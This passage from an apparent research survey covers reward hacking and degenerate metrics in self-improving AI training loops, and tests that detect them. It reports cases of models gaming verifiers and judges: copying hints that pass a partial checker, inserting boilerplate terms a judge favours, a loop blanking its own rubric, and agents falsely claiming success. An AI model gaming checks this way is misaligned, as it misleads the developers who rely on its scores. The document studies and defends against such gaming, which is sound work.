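The reward rises by 20 points while correct answers fall by five. The verifier hasn't changed, but its specificity has halved because the solver now makes more of the mistakes that the verifier misses.

Two effects compete here. If only 9% of accepted answers had remained wrong, accepting 20 points more answers would have added about 18 points of correct ones. But the wrong share rose to 40%, which cost about 23 points. Moya and colleagues state this as a general condition. Let p be the share of answers accepted and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. During training, the reward rises while correct answers fall if and only if, at some moment,

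p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

The left side is the rate at which the growing share of errors reduces the number of correct answers, and the right side is the rate at which higher acceptance increases it.

A second condition determines when q grows. For each group of answers, let s be the direction in which a small change to the solver's weights most increases the log-probability of that group. With C for correct answers, E for accepted errors and R for rejected answers, q grows if and only if

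(s_E − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + q × ‖s_E − s_C‖² > 0.

The first term is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour accepted errors even more. In the report-writing example, training the agent to support every sentence with a citation should favour good reports over thin ones, but it might favour copied reports even more, because their citations always fit. The second term is never negative, and for given directions it grows with q. The more accepted errors the solver already produces, the more they shape its training, which can make further accepted errors more likely. A sufficiently negative first term can prevent this.

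In the simplest case, there is one answer of each kind, and training can adjust each answer's probability separately. The share of accepted errors then grows only if the error is already more likely than the correct answer. In the table, the error starts at 5% and the correct answer at 50%, so the share would shrink. The change in the table must therefore depend on something else, such as features that the accepted errors have in common with correct answers.

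In simulations by Moya and colleagues, the change in correctness also depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. When that share was 10%, correctness improved along with the reward. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout.

They found a much larger effect in a language model trained on a task designed to be easy to game. Qwen2-0.5B had to replace the digits in a sequence using given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint that had those two digits right and earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint always passed. The model was first trained on a mix of correct, copied and rejected answers, then on the verifier's reward for 20 rounds. On test prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

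Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone can't reveal such errors. Two runs could have identical records, with the same prompts, answers and verdicts, even if every accepted answer is correct in one run and 40% are wrong in the other. An alarm based only on those records would go off in both runs or in neither.

Outside knowledge removes this limit. When a random quarter of the accepted answers were checked for correctness and the results were used to adjust each update, the model got 95.2% of test prompts right. The proofs assume a fixed verifier, but in a co-evolved loop, revising the metric can also change which errors it accepts.

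### How much do ordinary false passes matter?

Ordinary software tests pass some wrong programs, even though they usually don't come with a hint about how to defeat them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examined whether this harms training, in an experiment with preregistered main analyses. MBPP, a set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and an extension called MBPP+ adds about 105. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 problems, rewarding it with either the original tests or the extra ones. Each version ran for 400 steps with five random seeds, and Zhang used the extra tests to score both on held-out problems.

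In the main result, the model trained on the extra tests finished only 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang had decided beforehand to treat any gap below 1.5 points as acceptable. Both models improved by two to three points on held-out MBPP problems, so the gap wasn't small because training had failed. The final scoring used the extra tests, which should, if anything, have favoured the model trained on them.

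The original tests inflated the training reward, which was 8.37 points higher than with the extra tests. About 15% of the programs rewarded under the original tests failed the extra ones. Zhang audited all 2,821 of these programs and judged 48% to be definitely wrong, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%. Most of the rest failed because of some other fault, such as an extra test that rejected correct code or used an invalid input.

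The false passes were concentrated in a minority of problems, which Zhang could largely identify before training. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and Zhang calculated the share of programs passing the original tests that failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false passes during training. On problems flagged this way, 46% of rewarded programs were false passes, compared with 2% on the rest.

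Training didn't make false passes more common. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, and for the problem with the most persistent false passes, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different. This variety may explain why the result differs so much from that of the digit task. Copying a hint is a single trick that works on every prompt, but the bugs in these programs had little in common, so rewarding one would do little to encourage another. Zhang did not test this explanation directly.

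Runs of 800 steps with two other models also showed no growth, although for one model the test would probably have missed a rise of four points. The result suggests that scattered false passes can be fairly harmless. However, all the models were small and the problems short, so larger models might still find a way to exploit weak tests.

### One edit that satisfies the judge everywhere

A self-improving agent can also find a trick that works on nearly every case. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes this happening in the production system whose pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The agent reviewed contracts for policy violations and explained its findings, and a judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. Another model repeatedly rewrote the agent's prompt to raise the score. One edit made the agent begin every explanation with boilerplate full of terms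 the judge favoured.

The edit taught the agent nothing about contracts. Nothing in the edit history had pointed to those terms, but using them was an easier way to raise the score than finding violations more accurately. Most of Wahi's test suites had fewer than 20 cases, but repeated runs usually differed by at most one case, so chance is unlikely to explain a 57-point rise. Evolved skills also gamed the report rubric in Double Ratchet, a loop that a later section describes.

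Another of Wahi's loops improved the judge itself. The judge rated code from 1 to 5, and a second model rewrote the judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to human reference ratings. One edit replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, and the software silently recorded a 3 each time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because a constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the judge's scattered fours and fives. The loop adopted this degenerate metric because its error was lower, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

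Four rounds of rewriting the rubric with stricter definitions and new rules never raised this judge's exact agreement with the reference ratings above the original 46.3%. In the next round, Wahi kept the rubric's wording and had the judge give its reasons before its score. Agreement rose to 51.9%, or 28 of 54 code directories, compared with 25 for the original prompt. The gain is small, and a model had produced the reference ratings for 39 of the directories.

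### Repairing the metric during training

EvoRS revises both the metric's criteria and how the metric turns judgments into a reward. The metric is a graph in which some nodes score an output and others combine the scores. Every five training steps, GPT-5.4 reads recent outputs and their scores, looks for a fault in the metric and proposes repairs. EvoRS then rescores the same outputs with the current metric and each repaired version. It adopts a repair only if it corrects the faulty scores without marking down good outputs or erasing useful differences between scores.

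Li and colleagues used this method to train Qwen3-4B on writing tasks. GPT-5.4 noticed that outputs with unfilled placeholders, word-count labels and other template residue were still earning high rewards. At step 15, the loop added a check for such residue:

final reward = score on the other criteria × residue check,

where the check is at most 1. Multiplying makes the penalty much harder to offset. Suppose an output scores 0.9 on four other criteria and 0.2 on the residue check. If the check were a fifth criterion of equal weight, the output would still score 0.76, but multiplying gives 0.18.

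The first version of the check missed many cases, so the loop tightened it at step 20 and several times afterwards. The loop also rejected some repairs, including one that penalised ordinary technical writing. At step 90, GPT-5.4 tried a different way of scoring the check, which gave full marks whenever it failed to extract any flaws. Rescoring earlier outputs showed that the proposed check always passed, so this repair would also have been degenerate.

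The table compares EvoRS with other ways of training the same model. Three outside judges rated writing quality. A separate audit looked for gaming, such as invented statistics or claims that the text met the required length. Li and colleagues defined these patterns before comparing the methods and did not show them to GPT-5.4.

| Training | Writing quality | Outputs with gaming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 7.7% |
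| Fixed rubric for all prompts | 56.3 | 13.8% |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% |
| Criteria added during training | 56.2 | 11.0% |
| Rubrics made by comparing outputs | 56.4 | 10.1% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% |

With fixed rubrics, quality improved while gaming nearly doubled, so a rising reward reflected both better writing and more exploitation of the metric. EvoRS reduced gaming, but its quality advantage was small. In a direct comparison with fixed rubrics for each prompt, it scored higher on 502 of 994 tasks and lower on 463.

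Gaming also fell when the metric stayed fixed during training. When Li and colleagues trained a new solver with the finished EvoRS metric from the start, 5.4% of its outputs showed gaming. When they allowed EvoRS to change the criteria but not how it scored or combined them, the figure was 6.0%. Both solvers wrote slightly worse than one trained with full EvoRS, and the gap was larger in role-play. Role-play quality was 65.7 with full EvoRS, 61.2 when only the criteria could change, and 60.6 with the finished metric, about the same as without training (60.9).

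EvoRS had no trusted labels, so it could repair only faults that GPT-5.4 recognised from the outputs and scores. An unfilled placeholder is easy to recognise in the text, but disguised copying would be much harder to spot without the original source.

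## Which tests reveal a degenerate metric?

A degenerate metric scores good and bad outputs nearly the same, so the quickest way to find one is to score an output that is certainly bad. Other tests involve damaging good outputs, re-scoring old ones, or comparing the metric with a second judge. No single test is enough. For example, a metric that accepts every output fails a test with planted faults but gets a perfect result on a test for formatting tricks.

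### Score an empty output

Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, propose a rule for deciding whether a metric can serve as a headline result. It compares a null agent, which does nothing, with a reference agent. The metric f is admissible only if

f(null agent) + ε ≤ f(reference agent), where ε > 0.

The null agent might return an empty file, an empty answer or a run with no tool calls. The rule also forbids optimising against a metric that fails the check. A constant metric always fails the check, whether it passes everything or rejects everything, because it gives both agents the same score.

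The rule came out of a project at the software company EPAM Systems, where an agent translated Oracle database code into PostgreSQL. An empty migration outscored the agent on every headline metric the team had published so far. The team found two faulty metrics. One counted how often PostgreSQL accepted the translated code. PostgreSQL accepts the body of a function without checking that the things it refers to exist, so an agent could raise its score by wrapping statements in functions. About 78% of the acceptances proved nothing, and when the team counted only those in which PostgreSQL had checked the references, a headline difference of 6.15 percentage points shrank to 0.45, which could easily be due to chance.

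The other metric compared what the translated code printed with what Oracle printed. It gave two empty outputs a similarity of 1, and Oracle printed nothing for 11 of the first 20 test units. An empty migration therefore scored 1 on those 11 units and averaged at least 0.55 across the 20.

The null agent can also win because the reference agent is weak. In this project, the agent's only exact matches with Oracle's behaviour on the 20 units were trivial until the fifth fix to its prompt. Even a good metric might have ranked such an agent close to an empty output. It helps to also score a solution known to be correct. If that fails to beat the empty output too, the metric is at fault.

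An empty output is easy to reject, however. A metric that checks only length would reject it but pass any text that is long enough. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes bad outputs that are harder to detect. One is an answer to a different task of the same kind, which is fluent and about the right length but useless. Another reverses the verdict of a text, such as a peer review, but keeps its structure and vocabulary. In the report-writing example, a good test would be a good report on a different diet, which discusses trials and cites them accurately but doesn't answer the question.

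These checks take only a few scoring calls. Grynets and colleagues describe the metrics their check caught, but they don't measure how often it catches bad metrics. The check can't detect a metric that rejects useless outputs but passes plausible mistakes.

### Plant known faults

A developer can measure how many plausible mistakes a metric misses by putting known faults into working outputs. *WebGrader* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2026) did this for a grader of websites written by language models. The grader uses the request for a website to identify which interactions the site must support, then performs them in a browser, and a model judges the recorded evidence.

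Chen and colleagues built 100 working web applications and made eight copies of each, putting one fault in each copy's source code. They kept a fault only if the faulty version behaved differently from the clean one when run, which left 778 faults. They kept each application and its faulty copies in the same split, so the test faults came from applications that had not been used to develop the grader. The table shows how four graders did on the 20 clean and 160 faulty applications in the test set.

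| Grader | Clean applications accepted | Faults caught | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 90% | 20% | 0.10 |
| Model that operates the website | 80% | 60% | 0.40 |
| WebGrader before revision | 80% | 65% | 0.45 |
| WebGrader | 95% | 85% | 0.80 |

The share of faults caught is the grader's specificity, although the paper calls it recall and uses "specificity" for the share of clean applications accepted. The paper also reports precision, the share of alarms that were correct. The rule-based grader missed four faults in five but still had 94.1% precision, because the test set has eight faulty applications for every clean one, so most alarms would be correct even if raised at random. With equal numbers of each, its precision would be about 67%.

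One faulty application displays a message that a record was added successfully, but its table has four rows before and after. A grader that relies on the message alone would pass the application, just as the judges in Advani's study accepted agents' false claims of success. WebGrader also checks the table. It caught 95% of immediately visible faults, 84% of hidden faults, and 79% of faults that took four or more steps to reach.

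Planted faults can also help select a metric. A language model studied WebGrader's mistakes on 60 of the applications and proposed revisions. The loop adopted a revision only if it improved the results on 20 other applications without breaking any case the grader already handled correctly. A more lenient revision would gain little under this rule, because it would miss more faults. Chen and colleagues then froze the grader and used it to train an eight-billion-parameter model. The model scored 52.0% on the functional tests of an outside benchmark, compared with 44.1% when trained with the unrevised grader.

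The main weakness of planted faults is that they may not resemble the faults the solver produces. Each faulty application contains one local mistake in code that otherwise works. A solver trained against the grader might instead learn to build sites that support the expected interactions and little else. The grader's results on the planted faults would stay the same, so they would not reveal the problem.

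### Degrade good outputs

For open-ended text, a simpler approach is to damage a good output and check that its score falls. Xu and colleagues, for example, delete every other sentence or compress the text to a tenth of its length, then test whether the average score drops significantly. A metric that gives every output the same score fails this test.

In *Litmus*, Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used a test of this kind on a system that writes metrics for an AI pipeline. The system, also called Litmus, bases its metrics on the pipeline's source code and its developers' answers about what should count as success. For each of three pipelines, they corrupted ten outputs at five levels of severity and measured how the scores responded. The metrics' degradation sensitivity was 0.77 for sorting financial accounts, 0.94 for answering scientific questions and 0.84 for assessing audit risks.

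A metric that is highly sensitive to damage may still be bad at judging ordinary outputs. The table compares Litmus with two methods in which a judge writes its own rubric. It shows the correlation between each method's scores and the correct labels on 58 undamaged answers to scientific questions, with three different models as the judge.

| Method | Degradation sensitivity | Correlation, Claude | Correlation, GPT-5.5 | Correlation, GPT-4o |
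|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litmus | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| New rubric for each question | 0.95 | −0.06 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| One rubric for all questions | 0.95 | −0.12 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

With Claude as the judge, the two rubric methods were slightly more sensitive to corrupted answers than Litmus was, but their scores had almost no relation to correctness. One likely reason is that corrupted answers look broken, while real wrong answers are often fluent. The same methods worked much better with the OpenAI models, so a developer has to test the rubric together with the judge that will apply it. The sample is small, but the difference is large enough to show that passing a degradation test is weak evidence that a metric tracks correctness.

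### Change the format or add padding

A metric can react to real faults and still reward tricks. The Evaluator Stress Test looks for one kind of trick, which is the use of formatting to raise a score. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, describe the version for text as follows:

1. Make five versions of an output with a different format, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings.
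2. Make five other versions that paraphrase the content or extract its main points but keep the format.
3. Score all the versions. Let ΔF be the original score minus the average score of the reformatted versions, and let ΔC be the original score minus the average score of the reworded versions.
4. Calculate G = ΔF ÷ (ΔF + ΔC + a small constant), and flag the output if G is above a threshold, which was 0.6 in the experiments.

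In one example, a clear summary has a ΔF of 0.08 and a ΔC of 0.15, so G is about 0.35 and the test doesn't flag it. A repetitive answer full of bullet points has a ΔF of 0.31 and a ΔC of −0.12. Its G is about 1.6, which is outside the range of 0 to 1 that the paper describes, but the test still flags it. If rewording had raised the score by more than 0.31, G would have been negative and the test would have missed the problem, so it is safer to check the two differences as well as the ratio.

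The test is designed to detect gameable metrics, not degenerate ones. It can't detect a metric that passes everything, because such a metric gives every version the same score, which makes G zero, the best possible result.

Akter and colleagues combined the stress test with two other detectors. One tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores, and the other detects correct answers reached by invalid reasoning. They tested all three together on 1,200 human-labelled examples. The headline precision of 74.2% and recall of 78.6% match the results for the best of the eight combinations of task and judge. In the ablation on all 1,200 examples, precision was 71.7% and recall 75.2%. Without the stress test, they fell to 68.1% and 70.8%.

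The next table shows the share of gamed outputs that each detector caught.

| Type of gaming | Stress test | Correlation with human scores | All detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent on format | 76% | 48% | 79% |
| Confident false statements | 14% | 70% | 72% |
| Agreeing with the user | 12% | 67% | 71% |
| Invented citations | 18% | 71% | 75% |

The stress test misses most tricks that survive a change of format, probably including disguised copying. Akter and colleagues also used only fixed judges. They suggest applying the test to a frozen copy of a judge that changes during training, but they haven't tried it.

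Xu and colleagues test a wider range of tricks, including adding meaningless filler and exaggerating every claim. A metric passes if its average score doesn't rise significantly. On tasks in peer review, summarisation and question answering, language-model judges correlated best with human ratings, but these tricks could still inflate their scores. A metric that gives every output the same score would pass all these tests, so they are useful only alongside tests with damaged outputs. A small sample also makes the tests too easy to pass, because even a real rise may not be statistically significant.

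### Re-score old outputs after each change of metric

When a loop changes the solver and the metric in the same round, a higher score could come from either change. SceneGen, from *ELMES+* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), has this problem. It writes rubrics and test data for judging how well language models teach. Each round, it generates questions and answers, scores them, and then revises both the rubric and the prompt that produces the data.

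After the first round, SceneGen freezes a small set of questions and answers and scores them again with each later rubric. Any change in their scores is either metric drift or noise in the judging. The system issues a warning if their average score changes by more than a set amount.

Suppose the pass rate in the report-writing loop rises from 60% to 80% after a round that changed both the agent and the rubric. A developer who kept the old reports and the old rubric can fill in all four combinations:

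| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Old reports | 60% | 76% |
| New reports | 64% | 80% |

The new reports score only four points higher than the old ones under either rubric. The other 16 points of the rise come from the new rubric, which also passes more of the old reports. If better reports had caused the whole rise, the old reports would still have scored 60% under the new rubric, and the new reports would have scored 80% under the old rubric.

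SceneGen re-scores only the old outputs, so its check can't show whether an improvement appears only under the new rubric. Suppose the old reports get 60% under both rubrics, while the new reports get 60% under the old rubric and 80% under the new one. Re-scoring the old reports would show no drift. Scoring the new reports with the old rubric as well would show that the improvement depends on the new rubric, but not why. The new rubric may reward something good that the old one missed, or the agent may have learned to exploit the new rubric.

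An improved rubric can also cause drift, as in the first example of the report-writing loop, so the developer needs to know which old outputs are bad. Comparing scores output by output is better than comparing averages, which can hide changes that cancel out.

Random variation in the judge can also look like drift. Grynets and colleagues found that one judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. They therefore repeat each measurement and count a difference only if it exceeds the sum of the two sets' ranges. Suppose repeated scoring of the old reports gives pass rates of 59% to 62% with the old rubric and 75% to 78% with the new one. The ranges add up to six points, so a 16-point difference counts. If the new reports' scores vary as much, their four-point lead doesn't count. The rule is very cautious, because with five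 repeats a difference must be about 5.8 times the standard deviation of a single run to be detected 80% of the time.

Another safeguard in SceneGen may make leniency worse. The system saves the data prompt and rubric with the highest average score, and reverts to them if a later version scores lower. Like the acceptance rule that DecoEvo was designed to avoid, this could select a more lenient rubric. The drift check would issue a warning but not block the choice. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the check issued warnings or whether they were right.

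### Watch the pass rate and the spread of scores

A loop already records its scores, so monitoring them takes almost no extra work. SceneGen uses the average and distribution of scores on each criterion to find criteria that are too strict, too lenient or poor at telling answers apart. A pass rate close to 100% is a good reason to investigate, but a strong solver can also reach it by doing the tasks well.

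A narrow spread of scores doesn't prove that a metric is useless. Liu and colleagues had human experts and several language models rate exam questions written by four models. The table shows the average ratings on a five-point scale.

| Author of the questions | Human experts | GPT-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.07 | 5.00 |
| InnoSpark | 3.98 | 4.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.96 | 4.98 |
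| GPT-4o | 2.82 | 4.72 |

GPT-4.1's averages lie within 0.3 points of each other, close to the top of the scale, while the experts' averages span more than a point. GPT-4.1 and the experts still ranked the same models best and worst, so GPT-4.1's scores are useful for ranking the models. But the scores would be degenerate in a loop that accepted any model with an average of at least 4, because all four models would pass, including the one that the experts rated 2.82.

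A wide spread of scores doesn't prove that a metric is good, because passing an arbitrary half of the outputs would also produce one. Comparing the metric's scores with labels or testing it on outputs with planted faults would expose this problem.

The pass rate also depends on how the loop treats inconclusive cases. While training its website-writing model, WebGrader made 12,124 checks, of which 5,930 were passes, 4,035 were failures and 2,159 were inconclusive. In 1,784 of the inconclusive cases, the website lacked the control or behaviour that the grader needed to test. Chen and colleagues counted these as failures, which gives a pass rate of 50.5%. Leaving out all the inconclusive cases would give 59.5%. Their choice is better for training, because otherwise the solver could raise its score by leaving out difficult features.

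### Ask a second judge

A second judge is easy to add, but its agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why. In a simple version of their model, each judge's error is the sum of a shared part c, which is the same for every judge, and an individual part u. If these parts are independent, then for J judges

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u) ÷ J,

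expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) ÷ J.

As with Sci-CoE's verification strategies, errors that the judges share remain in their average score and don't show up as disagreement. Suppose a panel of four judges has a shared error variance of 0.8 and an individual error variance of 0.2. Its disagreement is 0.15, but the variance of its average error is 0.85. A panel with a shared variance of 0.1 and an individual variance of 0.9 disagrees much more, at 0.675, but its average is more accurate, with an error variance of 0.325.

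If ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors, a panel of J equally noisy judges is worth

J ÷ (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For a panel of four real judges, Afrin and Shihab estimated this number at about 1.5. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figure for the panel may be somewhat higher. Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another language-model judge, and they show that random mistakes by that judge look like errors shared by the whole panel.

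They also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every judge overrates disguised copying by one point, the scores are the same as if the copied reports really were one point better. Telling these cases apart takes evidence from outside the panel, such as human labels or an executable test.

The earlier study *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) showed that answers which fool one judge can fool the others. It combined several reward models into ensembles and optimised against them. The ensembles reduced reward hacking, especially when their members already differed before being fine-tuned as reward models. But the members shared some failures, which a solver could exploit whichever members the ensemble contained.

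Keeping one trusted judge outside the loop doesn't fully solve the problem, because trusted judges can disagree. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families that they had kept out of the panel as measures of true quality. The two judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The result of an audit of open-ended work could therefore depend on which judge the developer chose.

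Disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is right. In Liu and colleagues' tests of guided tutoring, Gemini 2.5 Pro misread the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 rated its teaching at about 1.6 out of 5, while Gemini rated itself 4.0. Liu and colleagues describe this as self-preference. But the human experts, who noticed the misreading and marked it down for relevance, still gave an overall rating of 3.9, much closer to Gemini's rating than to those of the other two models.

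More judges can still help a little. Afrin and Shihab had judges choose among a small model's answers to mathematics problems. A panel of five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges' scores clearly beat a plain average.

Disagreement also helps decide what to inspect. In the database project, Grynets and colleagues found the first translation that had been accepted but was silently wrong because a second model's translation behaved differently.

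### In what order should the tests run?

Grynets and colleagues recommend looking for faults in the measuring software before blaming the system under test. In their project, a network outage had appeared in the results as 109 failed translations. Extending that principle to a loop that changes its own metric suggests the following order, from cheap to expensive:

1. **Check the logs.** Look for outages, missing scores, undecided cases and sudden changes in the pass rate or spread. This can rule out software faults such as the one in Wahi's loop, which recorded a 3 whenever the judge gave no rating.
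2. **Score a few extreme outputs.** Use an empty output, an answer to a different task and a solution known to be good. If the good solution doesn't clearly win, stop the loop and repair the metric. A clear win rules out a constant metric.
3. **Re-score old outputs.** Measure the judge's noise first. After each change of metric, score the old and new outputs with both versions. This can rule out the possibility that the whole rise in scores comes from a more lenient metric.
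4. **Plant faults.** A script or a language model can damage text cheaply, but realistic faults in software take more work. The result is an estimate of specificity for the kinds of fault included.
5. **Change the format and add padding.** The stress test needs ten extra scores for each output. A good result makes it less likely that the solver is exploiting the tricks tested.
6. **Ask a judge from another model family.** This can't rule out a shared error, so its main use is to pick outputs for people to examine.
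7. **Have people or reliable tests check the solver's latest outputs.** This is usually the most expensive step, but it can reveal errors that all the judges share. An audit outside the loop caught the gamed reports in Double Ratchet, for instance. The sample should include some outputs on which the judges agree, because a shared error produces no disagreement.

The first three steps need few enough resources to run after every change of metric. The other steps can run less often, but the developer needs to repeat them even if the metric stays the same, because its specificity can fall as the solver finds new kinds of mistake.

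## What changes when a metric is anchored to reference examples?

The tests in the previous section find a degenerate metric after a loop has produced one. An anchor set can stop the loop from adopting such a metric, because a metric that passes everything wrongly accepts every output labelled bad. The most direct evidence comes from a loop called Double Ratchet, whose metric became useless once its developers removed the anchor's safeguards. Other loops use trusted labels for a different purpose or not at all, and some of them still improve their solvers substantially.

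### Ten labelled examples

In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang and colleagues built Double Ratchet to improve an agent's skills and the metric that scores them at the same time. The metric combines small detectors, each of which checks for one kind of flaw. For the report-writing agent, one detector might check for copied passages and another for claims without a citation. Such a metric is easier to inspect than a judge that returns a single score, because a developer can see which detector lowered an output's score.

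The loop searches for good combinations of detectors in what Zhang and colleagues call an evolutionary lifecycle. *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from much the same group, describes a lifecycle for skills, in which the loop retires skills that don't help, limits how many are active at once, and guides the model in writing new ones.

Three sources of evidence keep the metric in check:

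1. The loop trains the metric to agree with an anchor set of ten reference items.
2. It also favours consensus over outputs that have no labels.
3. A held-out anchor, which the loop never reads, serves to audit the result.

Each source makes up for a weakness in another. Ten labelled items can't determine a metric, since many combinations of detectors could agree with all ten and still disagree about other outputs. Unlabelled outputs are easy to get, so a loop can use many of them to narrow the choice. Consensus alone would not rule out detectors that never find a fault, but the labelled items penalize that solution, as the exact-text check did in SPELL, provided that enough of those items are bad. Because the search can fit the ten items by chance, a separate anchor is needed to check whether the agreement extends beyond those ten.

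### Recovering more than the whole gain

Zhang and colleagues had no existing metric to beat, so they asked how much of the benefit of an accurate metric their evolved metric could provide. They ran the same skill loop with ground truth, or with the best available rubric, and compared the gains on held-out tasks:

recovered gain = (score with the evolved metric − starting score) ÷ (score with the reference metric − starting score).

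They did this for three kinds of work: writing code (MBPP+), turning questions about company data into database queries (Spider 2.0-Snow), and writing reports that have no reference answer. The evolved metric recovered 88% to 110% of the gain.

Suppose an agent starts at 50% and reaches 60% when ground truth guides the loop. Recovering 88% of that gain means reaching 58.8%, and recovering 110% means reaching 61%. These results differ by only 2.2 points, which could easily be due to chance on a small test set. If ground truth had added only two points, a change of 0.2 points would move the recovered gain by 10 percentage points.

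A figure above 100% can also reflect a real advantage. A detector that identifies a specific drawback may help the loop revise a skill more than a pass or fail does. The loop guided by ground truth may also overfit its training tasks. For reports, the reference is presumably a rubric, which can be wrong, so an evolved metric could be more accurate. For code, the evolved metric can't be more accurate than the ground truth, because the ground truth determines which answers are correct.

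The recovered gain measures the skills, so it is only indirect evidence about the metric. A metric could miss many bad outputs and still lead the loop to useful skills, as long as it detected the faults those skills correct.

### What happened without the anchor's safeguards

When Zhang and colleagues then removed the anchor guards from the system, the metric collapsed into what they call a vacuous detector. Removing the lifecycle did not have this effect.

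We would expect this if the lifecycle mainly helps the search find good detectors, while the anchor determines what counts as good. A loop that retires weak detectors still needs a standard for deciding which ones are weak. If consensus is the only standard left, a detector that never flags anything meets it as well as any other.

If the vacuous metric passed everything, high agreement on a mostly good set could have hidden the collapse.

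### Skills that gamed the report rubric

The anchor did not prevent every failure. In the report-writing experiment, the skills evolved to game the rubric. An independent judge caught the problem, and Zhang and colleagues fixed it by adding one detector. A judge that took the task into account then preferred the evolved reports to the pre-evolution ones in 77% of decided pairs.

A fixed anchor can miss this kind of failure because its reference examples may not include the new trick. The independent judge could detect the trick because it evaluated the skills' current outputs and its verdict had not guided their development.

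The repair also shows a practical advantage of building a metric from detectors. Adding a detector doesn't change the others, whereas rewriting a judge's prompt can change any of its verdicts.

The 77% excludes pairs on which the judge reached no decision. If 40 of 100 pairs were undecided, the judge would have preferred the evolved report in about 46 pairs and the old one in 14. The old reports came from the agent before this evolution, so the comparison shows that the repaired skills were an improvement, but not that they were as good as skills developed with a sound metric from the beginning. The judge is also a metric, and there are flaws it fails to detect.

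### Fifty labelled conversations

*GrowLoop*, the system for evaluating conversations, refines its rubric on a larger anchor set of 50 conversations with four responses each. Three experts rated every response as fatal, poor or good, and the set includes only conversations where they agreed on all four ratings. They rated 67 of the 200 responses as fatal, so a safety rubric that never flagged anything would be wrong about a third of the time, which makes this form of degeneration easy to detect.

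Requiring unanimous ratings gives the loop clean labels but removes the borderline cases, so a rubric could fit all 200 responses and still be unreliable on cases experts find difficult to judge.

The audit has a different weakness, because it used 178 other conversations that the loop had generated with the help of the rubric under test. These conversations probably contain few problems that the rubric doesn't cover. The audit's labels are trustworthy, since the same three experts rated the 712 responses.

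### A loop with no labels

Verify by Doing, the loop that Lin and colleagues tested on office workflows and banking conversations, has no labelled examples. Its evaluator gathers evidence from the task instead. In a budget workbook task, for example, the first checks covered only labels and headers, which can be present even if the totals are wrong. An updated evaluator also read the expense and revenue cells.

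Several parts of the loop never change, including the task's requirements and the instructions for choosing between outputs. The loop also tests changes to the solver separately from changes to the evaluator. It adopts an edit to the solver only if the edited solver's new output wins two comparisons, each run in both orders. If an improved evaluator selects an older output, that doesn't count toward adopting the edit.

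On AutomationBench, the evaluator's own inspections mattered more to the pass rate than revisions to the evaluator. The pass rate was 37.0% with both, 35.4% without revisions, and 34.3% when the evaluator relied on existing records instead of its own inspections.

Lin and colleagues also isolated the metric by giving different evaluators the same six outputs for each task. The initial evaluator chose a passing output on 31.2% of tasks, and the evolved one on 35.8%. Since the outputs were identical, the improvement must have come from better judgement. They also found that the loop had rejected 89.3% of the solver edits that made the result worse, which in this report's terms is the specificity of its acceptance rule. But about 22% of the accepted edits that changed the result made it worse. In one finance task, the evaluator mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and selected a failing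 output.

The Huxley–Gödel Machine reached 42.6% when AutomationBench's own scores guided its search and 31.8% without them, so trusted feedback added 10.8 points. Verify by Doing made up about half of that difference without labels. It finished 5.6 points behind the search guided by the benchmark's scores, but that gap reflects differences in both feedback and search method.

The 42.6% is also a generous reference point, because the search chose its final output using the benchmark's scores for the same tasks on which Lin and colleagues tested it. A developer with a small anchor set would have labels for a few examples, not for every new task.

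One of the competing methods was an adapted Red Queen Gödel Machine. The original, by Iacob and colleagues, uses labelled anchors to decide when to replace its evaluator. Lin and colleagues' setting allowed no labels, so they instead used a model's assessment of how well the evidence supported each report. The adapted method reached 33.7%, but this is weak evidence of how the original would have performed with its anchors.

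### Labels that only choose the checkpoint

*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) uses labels to test changes to the metric, but not to decide what those changes should be. It edits the prompts of a solver and a grader in alternate rounds. An update agent reads the solver's work and the grader's reports, searches the web for good practice, and makes a few edits to one of the two prompts. The agent sees no reference answers. After each round, DUET tests the solver and the grader on a few labelled validation tasks and saves the best version of each. It stops when neither has improved for ten rounds.

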